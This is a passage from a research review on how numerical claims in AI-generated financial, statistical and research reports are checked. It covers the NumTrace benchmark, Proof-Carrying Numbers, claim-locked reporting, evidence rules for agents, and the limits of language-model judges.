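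A checker cannot reject every citation to a different cell, because two cells may state the same fact. For example, one year's closing balance is often the next year's opening balance. Xu and colleagues built 36 test cases by moving a citation to another cell with the same number, and asked a reviewer whether the evidence still supported the calculation. Both the original and the new citation supported it in 19 cases, and only the original did in 15. Since the digits always matched, telling valid citations from invalid ones requires knowing what each number measures.

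The same problem arises in research papers written by AI agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five unsupported numbers in these papers were real values from the agent's files attached to the wrong thing.

### Three verdicts instead of one

Zhu and colleagues built NumTrace, a benchmark from October 2026, to measure how often financial agents make such errors. It has 540 questions about a fixed set of 2,163 documents from the SEC's public database. The questions cover financial statements (120), deferred pay that companies owe their executives (200), and Form 13F, on which large investment managers list the shares they hold (220).

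Each agent writes up to six search queries per question and gets five passages for each query. It quotes the lines it needs, chooses the formulas and writes a short report with citations. Ordinary code does the searching and the arithmetic.

For every number in the report, a scoring program records five binding fields: entity, concept (the quantity), period, unit and scope. It then gives three separate verdicts:

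- Value: the digits match the cited entry. For a calculated number, the inputs must match their sources and the arithmetic must be right.
- Binding: the number refers to what the text says it refers to, in all five fields.
- Support: the cited document is an authoritative one that no later version has replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding.

One question asks how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a Form 13F filing, so the answer passes on value. But 256 is the holding of only one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. The answer fails on binding, because the entity and scope are wrong, and on support, because the cited row does not give the group's total.

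The other three fields can go wrong in similar ways:

| Field | What the agent reported | What the number was | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's debt due within a year: $4,892 million | Only the long-term debt due within a year, without bank loans | $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026: $7,832 million | The figure from a first-quarter report | $9,227 million |
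| Unit | An amount in JPMorgan's deferred pay table: $0.54 million | $542, misread as thousands of dollars | $542 |

Occasionally an answer is right even though the number was taken from the wrong place. One agent took Apple's 50% limit on deferred pay from the fiscal 2024 shareholder document, although the question asked about fiscal 2022. The limit was the same in both years, so checking the answer against an answer key would not have caught the mistake.

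Zhu and colleagues call a number that passes on value but fails on binding "right number, wrong account". Let Vᵢ be 1 if claim i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. For N scored claims, the rate of these wrong-account errors is

r = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

Each term is 1 only if the value is right and the binding is wrong. Calculating r therefore requires both verdicts for each claim, because the overall pass rates do not determine it. Zhu and colleagues imagine two sets of 100 claims, each with 90 claims passing on value and 90 passing on binding. In the first set, the same ten claims fail both tests, so r is zero. In the second, ten claims fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, so r is 10%.

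### What the agents got wrong

The table gives the results as percentages of scored claims.

| Filing type | Agent | Claims scored | Value | Binding | Support | Wrong-account errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 338 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 1.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 280 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 0.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 335 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
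| Deferred pay | Claude Opus 5.5 | 693 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 680 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 741 | 98.4 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 6.2 |
| Form 13F | Claude Opus 5.5 | 423 | 97.9 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 387 | 97.7 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 17.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 492 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 34.3 |
| All | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 6.2 |
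| | GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 14.9 |

Claude and GPT made few errors on financial statements and deferred pay, but many more on Form 13F. One likely reason is that the meaning of a number on Form 13F often depends on rules not printed beside it. For example, values are in thousands of dollars in filings before January 3, 2023, and in dollars after that. The form also lacks the XBRL facts from which VeriFin takes its bindings, so Zhu and colleagues had to write their own rules for it. But missing XBRL tags can't fully explain the errors, because the deferred pay tables are mostly untagged too.

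Wrong-account errors made up 81.8% of Claude's claims that failed at least one of the three tests, 77% of GPT's and 67.5% of DeepSeek's. These shares depend partly on how Zhu and colleagues scored the claims. Their value test ignores scale, so an amount that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 passes the value test but fails the binding test. The value test also doesn't check whether an amount has the same sign as the correct answer.

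The treatment of calculated numbers matters more. If an agent does the arithmetic correctly but gets a different result from the answer key, the claim passes on value but fails on binding. The agent may have answered the wrong question without mislabelling any number. Leaving out claims that failed on binding only for this reason lowers the shares of wrong-account errors to 72%, 62% and 54%. These errors are still the majority for all three agents, though only narrowly for DeepSeek.

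The hardest questions were about groups of affiliated managers, like Point72. On these, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but only 41.9 to 48.5% passed the binding check. When the question was about one manager's own position on the same form, 87.8 to 100% passed the binding check. The group questions were 11% of the benchmark but produced 172 of the 394 wrong-account errors. Half of those errors gave one manager's own holding as the group's total. For example, Claude reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was only Jennison Associates' holding. The group's total was 28,526,203.

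The rates for groups are very uncertain because the 60 questions cover only nine usable groups. Claude's binding pass rate was 48.5%, with a 95% interval of 28.6% to 68.1% after Zhu and colleagues allowed for the small number of groups.

The agents also may not have seen all the evidence. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches found every passage needed for only 57% of questions, and for only 10% of questions about a manager's three largest holdings. Some errors on Form 13F therefore began with an incomplete search. But an agent that has found only one firm's row could still say so instead of presenting it as the group's total.

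### Claims without a score

The scorer skips a claim if the cited source contains no number that the scorer has linked to a known fact and the claim doesn't match any part of the answer key. It skipped 36.8% of Claude's numerical claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT's. For Form 13F, where most of the errors were, it skipped 471 of Claude's 894 claims. Nobody knows whether the skipped claims were better or worse than the rest.

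The agents also refused requested items at different rates, about 17 to 18% for Claude and GPT and 3.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's pass rates may therefore be lower partly because it attempted harder items. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues do not rank the agents.

### Errors in the scorer

An early version of the scorer gave Claude a binding pass rate of 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were the scorer's mistakes. For example, it had misread periods written in ordinary words and treated explicit refusals as missing answers. After they fixed 18 kinds of mistake, the pass rate rose to 93.8% with the same Claude outputs, answer key and documents.

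The measured failure rate fell from 29.2% to 6.2% because nearly four-fifths of the original failures were the scorer's mistakes rather than Claude's binding errors. Running the scorer again would have repeated those mistakes, so someone had to compare the failed claims with the filings.

However, this kind of debugging tends to push the pass rate up, because reading only the failures can reveal correct claims that the scorer rejected but not incorrect claims that it accepted. The fixes also came from Claude's answers alone, so they may suit Claude's writing style better than the other two agents' styles. The scorer still has at least one known fault in how it matches a bare year to a company's fiscal year, which probably makes DeepSeek look worse on deferred pay.

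Zhu and colleagues froze the scorer and had a financial analyst check 360 claims, half of which had passed every test, to look for errors in both directions. The analyst could see labels from two language models, which may have influenced some judgments. After adjusting the results to represent all scored claims, they found that about 20% of the binding failures were actually correct and about 5% of the binding passes were wrong. Passes are much more common than failures, so the wrong passes outnumbered the wrong failures, and the analyst's overall binding pass rate was 88.0%, lower than the scorer's 90.6%.

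The analyst's figure for Claude was almost the same as the scorer's, but the figure for GPT fell from the scorer's 94.4% to 89.7%. That would put GPT below Claude, although the margins of error overlap. On value, the analyst overturned 26 of the 31 failures in the sample and put the true pass rate at 99.7%, so wrong digits were even rarer than the scorer's results implied.

On the group questions, the analyst found more errors than the scorer did. Of 14 sampled claims that had passed the scorer's binding check, 11 were wrong, while only one of the 59 that had failed it was correct. The agents' true pass rate on those questions is probably well below the 42 to 49% the scorer reported.

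## Can numbers be tied to their source before the text is written?

A checker that receives a finished report has to find each number and work out what it refers to. Software can avoid some of this work by controlling the numbers earlier, for example by making the model attach a source to each number or by inserting the numbers itself.

Attaching a source is not enough on its own. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researches a topic in a database and on the web, then writes a report. Every finding from the database comes with the SQL query that produced it. One of the researchers checked 50 of these numerical claims, taken from 18 reports on armed conflicts, against each claim's query and the table the query returned.

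| What the researcher checked | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the query answer the question? | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Does the number in the report match the query's result? | 86% | 4% | 10% |

None of the queries was clearly wrong, but five of the 50 claims did not match what their queries had returned, even though a language model had already checked each section against its sources. The system revised the text after that check, which may have introduced some of the errors. With only 50 claims, a 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 4 to 21%. The system used GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which are now more than a year old.

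The correct results were already on file, so a program could have compared them with the text before anyone read it.

### A source record for every number

In September 2025, Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposed a way to make this comparison whenever a chatbot displays a number. The method, Proof-Carrying Numbers, applies to values that the chatbot has fetched from a database. Each value arrives in a record with seven fields:

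(ID, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata)

For example, the record for Philippine economic growth in 2024 has "GDP growth" as its indicator, the Philippines as its entity, 5.7 as its value and % as its unit. The metadata can include the dataset version.

The model's instructions tell it to put a tag around every number it takes from these records, with the record's ID in the tag. A checker then looks up the record and compares the two values. Let x be the number in the text, converted to the record's unit, and let r be the value in the record. Solatorio defines four kinds of match:

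- Exact: x = r.
- Rounded to k decimal places: roundₖ(x) = roundₖ(r).
- Alias: x × s = r, where s is a permitted scale, such as 1,000 for "K" or "thousand".
- Tolerance: |x − r| ≤ max(δ, ρ|r|), and the text includes a permitted word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportion of the source value.

A policy lists the kinds of match the checker may accept. If the absolute tolerance δ is 0.2 and the relative tolerance ρ is 5%, the margin around 5.7 is 0.285, the larger of 0.2 and 5% of 5.7. "About 5.5%" then passes, but "5.5%" without "about" doesn't. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish suitable policies with their data, such as exact matches for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth.

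Exact matching is often too strict for ordinary statistics. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact policy produced a warning. A policy that rounded to two decimal places would have accepted the number. But the rounding rule as written is too loose because it rounds both values. If the policy rounds to whole percentages, 6.4% matches 5.7% because both round to 6%. Requiring the number in the text to equal the rounded source value, x = roundₖ(r), would fix this.

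After the comparison, the renderer (the software that displays the text) puts a check mark on each tagged number that passes and a warning on each one that fails. Untagged numbers get no mark, so the reader can see that they haven't been checked. The model doesn't control this status, so typing "verified" after a number doesn't make it verified. But a check mark typed by the model could still mislead a reader unless the renderer removes it or makes its own marks look different.

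### What the check mark guarantees

Solatorio proves several properties of the method. The most important is soundness. Let t be a tagged number, C the set of fetched records and Π the policy. Soundness means that

if t has a check mark, then C contains a record c with R(t, c; Π) = 1

where R is 1 if the number matches the record under the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The method is also fail-closed: a number can't get a check mark if its tag is missing, if the tag points to a record that doesn't exist, or if the comparison fails. A further result is that a stricter policy can remove check marks but never add them. The proofs are short, because the checker gives a check mark only after it has found a match.

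The tag also makes chance matches much less likely, because the checker compares the number with one record instead of searching the whole source. In the earlier example of a search through 2,000 three-digit values, this would cut the chance of a false match from about 86% to 0.1%.

However, the model chooses the record, and soundness does not cover the words around the number. Suppose the chatbot has also fetched Indonesia's growth, which is 5.0%. The model writes that the Philippine economy grew by 5.0% and tags the number with the Indonesian record's ID. The record exists and the values are equal, so the false sentence gets a check mark. The record includes the country, indicator and year, but none of the four formulas uses them. A tag for the wrong year or indicator would pass in the same way.

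This is a binding error, like the agents' errors on Form 13F. A reader could catch it by opening the details behind the mark, if the interface shows them, and seeing "Indonesia". The checker could catch it only by working out which country the sentence is about, which brings back the problem of interpreting finished text.

The World Bank has implemented the method in working software. Its *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* demonstrates the method in a chatbot, and its *Data AI Chatbot*, which other organisations can run themselves, offers it as an optional feature. The World Bank has also published packages that let developers add the method to their own products.

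There is much less evidence of how well it works. Solatorio reports that models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but gives no figures. The paper doesn't measure how many wrong numbers the method catches, how often models choose the wrong record, or whether readers understand the marks.

### Letting software write the claim

The Indonesian error would be harder to make if software inserted the country's name along with the number. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for statistical reports, called claim-locked reporting.

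Once a statistical analysis has finished, software turns the results into a ledger. Each entry holds one claim, with its source, its numbers, its direction (such as an increase or a decrease) and the strongest wording that the report may use. Another program looks for known risks of misinterpretation, and a third can respond by weakening the permitted wording or removing the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording. Fixed code then writes the numbers, tables and direction labels, and the language model writes only short passages to connect them.

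One of their examples comes from a study of brain scans from 248 people with obesity and 180 people of normal weight. The first analysis found 10,041 pairs of brain regions whose connections differed between the groups. When the researchers adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only eight remained. BMI had also defined the groups, so the original difference mostly reflected BMI rather than a separate effect of belonging to the obese group. Reporting only the 10,041 would therefore be misleading, even though the number matches its source. The ledger puts both numbers in the same claim, together with the 99.9% drop. It permits only cautious wording and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

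The software controls the numbers more firmly than the wording. The forbidden phrases reach the model as instructions, which it may not follow.

Fan and colleagues compared this method with six others. The most informative comparison is with a hybrid template, in which the model chooses the findings and numbers for a set of slots, and fixed code turns them into text. Code writes the digits in both methods, but only the hybrid template lets the model decide which numbers to report.

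Two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote several reports from each set of results. There were 20 reports per method on brain scans and 800 per method on clinical trials. To measure how consistent the reports were, the researchers compared the numbers in repeated reports on the same results. If A and B are the sets of numbers in two reports, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one report contains the numbers 10,041 and 8, and another contains 10,041 and 428, they share one of three distinct numbers, so the overlap is 33%. Numbers within 5% of each other count as the same, which makes the measure fairly lenient.

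The table shows five of the seven methods. The last column covers only a subset of 30 trials, with 120 reports per method, and leaves out reports whose direction was unclear.

| Method | Overlap, brain scans | Overlap, clinical trials | Trial reports that reversed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 32.3% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Free text, then revised by a model | 15.2% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Model fills in a fixed structure | 22.0% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
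| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The near-perfect overlap is unsurprising because the same code printed the same ledger each time. The gap between claim-locked reporting and the hybrid template is more informative. It was 37.4 percentage points on brain scans, with a wide 95% interval of 15.1 to 59.7 points, and 20.5 points on clinical trials. On the trials, however, having the model fill in a fixed structure worked better than the hybrid template. It scored 90%, only ten points below claim-locked reporting.

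Choosing the claims in advance seems to matter more than having code write the numbers. When the ledger fixed the claims but the model still wrote the numbers, the overlap on brain scans was 85%, compared with 61.1% for the hybrid template. Having code write the numbers too raised the overlap to 98%.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a report can be consistent and still be wrong every time, so the results on reversed findings are more important. Claim-locked reporting preserved the direction in 116 reports, reversed none and left four unclear. The hybrid template reversed 17 of the 119 results whose direction was clear. Every method received the correct direction in its input data, so the test shows that the ledger carries a known direction into the text, but not that the system can find the direction in a trial paper.

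Claim-locked reporting also did well at avoiding invented results, although a simple automatic check of the digits raised 181 flags for it on the clinical trials and only 89 for the hybrid template. When the researchers inspected the flags, they found that all 181 were harmless, while the hybrid template had 20 invented statistical results and free text had 47.

FActScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a text, was misleading too. It ranked claim-locked reporting last of the seven methods. It gave a perfect score to a free-text report that reversed a trial's result but reused the trial's numbers, and zero to a claim-locked report that correctly reported a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

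The results on wording were more modest. Claim-locked reports on brain scans averaged 0.75 sentences that used a strong word such as "robust" or "causal" without a hedge, compared with 2.25 for the hybrid template and 2.95 for free text. These counts come from word lists, which can miss a paraphrase. Four reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each text ranked the three methods in the same order.

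### Withholding figures that don't reproduce

A less restrictive approach lets the model decide what to report but publishes a figure only if a second calculation reproduces it. In *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, Singh and Sharma (2026) describe such a system at their company, CoreOps AI. The system writes regular reports on a customer's business data before anyone asks a question.

For each figure, an AI agent defines a calculation and attaches a separate "evidence query". A checker without a language model runs the evidence query and compares its result, e, with the figure, d. The figure passes if

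|d − e| / max(|d|, |e|, ε) ≤ 0.01

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Related figures and charts form a view, and the system withholds the whole view if any figure in it fails. If no view passes, it withholds the report.

The 1% limit allows for small differences between the two calculations, but it is much looser than a rounding rule. For revenue of $4,478 million, it allows a difference of about $45 million. The limit is strict enough to catch most figures taken from the wrong column, but not a wrong figure that is close to the right one. Singh and Sharma make the limit adjustable, so a company could set a stricter one.

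A bigger weakness is that the same agent writes the calculation and the evidence query, so both can contain the same mistake. Singh and Sharma acknowledge that "verification guards arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness." In their example, the system published a company's net sales tax as about 9.8 million rupees because the evidence query gave the same result. Net tax is the tax collected on sales minus the deductible tax on purchases. If both the calculation and the query deducted tax that the company couldn't claim, they would still agree, and the system would publish the wrong amount.

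Rerunning each query separately also can't show whether two figures are comparable. Liu and colleagues found that their system sometimes used different database columns to define "political violence" in different queries. Rerunning two such queries would reproduce both counts, but comparing the counts would be meaningless. They added a step that compares the queries and standardises their filters before the system writes the report. On ten topics, this raised the average consistency score, as judged by GPT-5, from 0.41 to 0.55 out of 1, so many inconsistencies evidently remained.

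Singh and Sharma's evidence comes from one customer, for whom the system examined ten tables and produced seven reports. They ran no controlled study and don't report how many figures the system withheld. A reader who sees only the surviving views can't tell whether the system left out something important.

### Which files count as evidence

All these methods need source data that the model could not have changed. This is hard to guarantee when an agent runs calculations and writes files in the same workspace, because a file's contents don't show whether the calculation engine produced a number or the model made it up.

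This is why the system in *Vibe-Trading* excludes as evidence anything the model wrote or edited, including its notes and summaries. Results from approved tools and the engine can qualify, subject to integrity checks. Excluding an accurate summary loses little, because the agent can cite the engine's original output instead.

The system also records which run of the engine produced each result. The researchers tested this with 24 claims about two artificial backtests, which are simulations of how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. Eight claims were correct, eight attributed one backtest's value to the other, and eight used invented values. The full checker accepted all the correct claims and rejected the rest. When the researchers pooled the values from both backtests without tracking their source, the checker accepted all eight swapped claims. When they excluded the engine's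 files from the evidence, it rejected even the correct claims. The test is small and the researchers designed the errors themselves, so it shows that the rules work as intended but not how often they would help in practice.

In four trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system saved the correct results every time but released only one complete answer. It removed figures from two answers as unsupported, and in the fourth trial it declined to confirm results it had saved correctly. A strict evidence rule can therefore hide correct results from users.

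The saved reports also contained an error that the numerical check did not prevent. Two of the trials calculated an option's theta, which measures how the option's price changes as time passes. Both reports gave the tool's correct value for the change per day but described it as the change per year. *Vibe-Trading* acknowledges that the checks don't cover every unit label and don't automatically cover saved report files.

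### The costs of tighter control

Most of these methods need data that someone has already organised. Proof-Carrying Numbers covers single values from a database, but not ratios or totals that the model calculates from them. In the sentence "Revenue rose 12% to $4.5 billion", the model could tag the $4.5 billion, but could tag the 12% only if the database contained the growth rate. Solatorio plans to add support for calculated values.

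Claim-locked reporting can include calculated values, such as the 99.9% drop in the brain-scan study, because fixed code works them out. However, someone has to define the types of claim, the risks and the permitted wording for each field. Fan and colleagues tested only trials with a significant increase or decrease. A finding of no significant difference would need its own ledger entry, with wording that doesn't imply that the treatment worked. The ledger will also preserve any errors in the original analysis.

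The extra control doesn't have to add time or tokens to each report. With DeepSeek writing the brain-scan reports, claim-locked reporting took a median of 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free text and 295 for free text followed by revision. It also used the fewest tokens of the methods compared, because the model had less to read and write. These figures don't include the work of setting up the system.

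The World Bank warns that a model may not follow the tagging format even when its instructions require it. An untagged number can't get a check mark, so a missing tag won't make a wrong number look verified. But if the model often omits tags, many correct numbers will appear unverified, and readers may stop paying attention to the marks.

Fixed wording could also make reports repetitive or leave out a detail that matters to a particular reader. Fan and colleagues didn't measure either problem. Their reviewers checked for overstatement, unsupported content and reversed results, but didn't rate how useful or readable the reports were.

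Solatorio warns that readers may also mistake a check mark on a number for approval of the whole answer. A check mark on a revenue figure, for example, doesn't cover the memo's explanation of why revenue rose. Solatorio recommends that interfaces state explicitly what the mark covers, but leaves it to future studies to examine how people respond to the marks.

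## Where do language models remain inside the checker, and what errors do they bring?

A language model often splits the text into claims, interprets them and writes the query before a checker's deterministic steps begin. If the model misinterprets a claim, the deterministic code will correctly calculate the answer to a different question.

*No Trace, No Claim* (2026) describes a database system in which fixed rules block any answer that the recorded steps do not support. The system answered 199 of 282 questions, and all 199 answers were supported, but only 54.8% of them were correct. The rest presumably reported the result of the wrong steps. The rules may still have helped, since a version that used plain SQL answered 266 questions and got 30.1% of those right.

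### Splitting the text into claims

The sentence "revenue rose 12% to $4.5 billion" contains two claims, and a checker has to separate them. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 sets of claims that a small model had extracted from biomedical answers. In 12 sets the model had split one fact into redundant claims, in eight it had merged several facts into one claim, and in three it had added a claim that the answer did not contain.

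Redundant claims mostly inflate the count, which also distorts any coverage figure. Merged claims are more dangerous. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. A checker that treated the revenue sentence as one claim could confirm the $4.5 billion and accept the 12% without checking it.

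Splitting a sentence too finely can strip a claim of its context, such as an opening "In Europe". The system in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids this by scoring each piece of evidence against the full claim.

A model may also correct a mistake in a claim while extracting it. If a memo says that revenue "fell from $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion" and the model extracts "rose", the checker will approve the corrected claim and miss the memo's error. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells the model to copy claims exactly, even if they seem wrong or contradictory. A program can enforce this by searching the original text for the extracted words.

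### Writing the query

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models query a database to check a claim. The benchmark uses 80 real databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far more than a model can read at once, so the model must use SQL queries, and may run up to 20. It then decides whether the data support the claim, contradict it, or don't contain enough information to settle it. The roughly 1,000 test claims are divided equally among the three answers, so guessing would get about a third right.

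Of the 30 models tested, 17 scored below 55%. GPT-5 mini did best with 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash with 80.1%. All 30 models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a full-size frontier model, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The best models made their errors in deciding what to query or in interpreting the results, rather than in SQL syntax. About 93% of GPT-5 mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran successfully, and failed queries were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The database presumably did the arithmetic correctly.

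GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also poor at abstaining. They recognised 78% and 68%, respectively, of the claims that the data could not settle, and gave a definite verdict on most of the others. Several small open models abstained too often. Qwen3 8B recognised 94% of the unanswerable claims, but gave the right verdict on only about 31% of the answerable ones.

Some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Theologitis and colleagues generated the claims from BIRD, an older collection of questions paired with SQL queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited 498 BIRD examples and found errors in 52.8% of them. In one example, the question is about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the query uses a column that includes kindergarten. When they corrected 100 examples and rescored 16 systems, one system's score rose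 from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

ClaimDB's test claims come from a part of BIRD that other researchers have partly cleaned up. But Theologitis and colleagues ran BIRD's SQL queries to get the answers, then discarded the queries before checking the claims. Their quality control compared each claim with the query's result, so it could not detect when a query had produced the wrong answer.

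Fixed rules can help check the query itself. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a system in which an agent translates a request into two SQL queries, and software tries to prove that they give the same result on every database that meets the owners' stated conditions. The software can return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. A language model may suggest repairs to a failed proof, but the proof checker Lean has to accept them. Comparing the queries would catch a mistake in one of them. But if the agent reads "grades 1 through 12" as including kindergarten both times, the proof will succeed even though both queries are wrong.

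### Leaving the comparison to a model

Some checkers also let a language model compare the numbers. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how well this works by altering numbers in real fact-checked claims. The models received each claim with its evidence and had to label it true or false. The table shows how often three of the models, with no worked examples in the prompt, correctly labeled a claim false after its originally true numbers were altered.

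| Change to the claim | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits of the same length | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| "About" plus a figure that is well off | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| A number about 10% too high, written in words | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| A minus sign before a percentage | 33% | 55% | 63% |
| Every digit replaced by "#" | 20% | 26% | 11% |

Replacing the digits in claims with symbols caused the accuracy drop of up to 62 points that Aarnes and Setty highlight for leading commercial models. This test is rather artificial because a claim with hidden digits states no number, and the models had no option to call it unverifiable. They often treated the symbols as a placeholder and filled in the number from the evidence.

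The minus signs matter more for real reports, although only 51 claims involved them. The models often treated the sign as a typing error, and a model that does this cannot tell 4% growth from a 4% decline.

Models also rejected correct claims. When the researchers replaced exact figures with correctly rounded ones and the word "about", Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of true claims fell from 83% to 61%. When they used a correct range instead, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%, it fell to 44%. GPT-5's acceptance changed by less than three points in both tests.

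Showing the models an example of each kind of alteration made them stricter. The version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering caught 88% of the minus signs, up from 59%, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%. In one case, where a claim gave $330,000 and the evidence gave $300,000, a model called the difference a minor discrepancy under the plain prompt and a significant mismatch when the prompt included the examples. Adding the examples had in effect changed the tolerance, though no one had chosen a value for it.

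These models are at least a year old, and some of the errors that researchers attribute to such judges are really errors in the tests. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They looked for cases in which at least one of four models disagreed with the official answer and three automated reviews found no fault in its reasoning. Human reviewers then read the 344 examples that remained:

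- In 117, the official answer was wrong.
- In 159, the right answer was debatable.
- In 68, the model was wrong.

So the models were clearly at fault in only a fifth of these disagreements. The selection favored the models, because the automated reviews had already removed cases with obviously poor reasoning. About a tenth of the debatable examples were about precision, such as whether a source value of 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. A declared tolerance settles such questions in advance.

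Correcting the answers and removing the debatable examples moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, from second to fifth among nine models from 2024 and early 2025. The wrong and debatable examples made up about 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

### When the evidence leaves something out

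A model can read its evidence correctly and still approve a false claim if the evidence is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. The agent received only the tool's message, which didn't indicate that there were more.

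To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote 40 test cases and gave agents the same search results in two wordings, one that left out key facts and one that stated them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every case five times with each wording, for 1,200 runs in total. In a separate test, the three models acted as checkers and had to decide whether the tool's output, in one wording or the other, supported a prepared false answer.

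| What the first wording left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: incomplete wording | Complete wording | False answers that checkers accepted: incomplete wording | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the document was not searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
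| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

In the first three rows, the complete wording reversed all 90 of the checkers' verdicts, even though the answers had not changed.

A rule-based checker would also have failed if it had relied on the tool's message, because the 20 in the answer matches the 20 in the message. To catch the error, it would have had to count the matching records in the archive.

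The last row describes agents mistakenly using document numbers as scan numbers, which identify scanned pages. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so the mistake produced no error message. Labelling the numbers hardly helped. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference, for example by refusing a document number where it expects a scan number.

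The question a checker is asked also affects its verdicts. Jeffries had two models judge 46 false answers that agents had written. When the models saw only the tool's output and were asked whether it supported the answer, they accepted the answer in 88 of 92 verdicts. Asking instead whether the answer was correct made no real difference, with 90 accepted. When the models were also given the missing facts, they accepted 56 when asked about support and none when asked about correctness.

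All the cases came from known faults in one system, so they don't show how common such faults are. The complete wording also included instructions for using the results, and the agents could not search again, although they can in normal use.

### The arguments for rules and for judges

The best argument for fixed rules is that anyone can repeat and inspect their verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran the same 293 claims through a small language model twice, with identical evidence and the temperature set to zero. The model changed its verdict on 20 of them. The number of correct verdicts in each of the three sets of claims changed by only one, because the changes nearly cancelled out. A model's overall accuracy can therefore be stable even if its verdicts are hard to rely on when someone has to defend a particular number.

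When a rule gives a wrong verdict, a person can find the faulty line, fix it and rerun the whole check, as Zhu and colleagues did when they repaired the NumTrace scorer. Rules are also fast enough to run after every edit. In *No Trace, No Claim*, checking a claim takes about 3.3 milliseconds once the model has finished running. Persuasive text in a source file also can't make a numerical comparison pass.

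The argument for judges is that rules can handle only a small part of what people write. "Margins recovered most of the ground they lost in 2024" depends on numbers, but a program can't test it until someone has chosen the margin, the dates and the meaning of "most". A judge can recognise a paraphrase, apply a qualification from two paragraphs earlier, or notice that a table covers the wrong subsidiary. VeriFin, by contrast, accepted fewer correct answers than a judge did on one set of questions. Answers it doesn't accept go unchecked unless someone checks them by hand.

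Fixed rules can also overturn a model's correct verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues' system applied four rules to each verdict its model gave, and any verdict that failed became "not enough information". One rule required the model to have marked at least one passage as supporting its verdict. On a set of 100 real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. Across all 293 claims, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 that had a definite answer. It had the complete evidence for 33 of these, but the model had abstained on 15 and the rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

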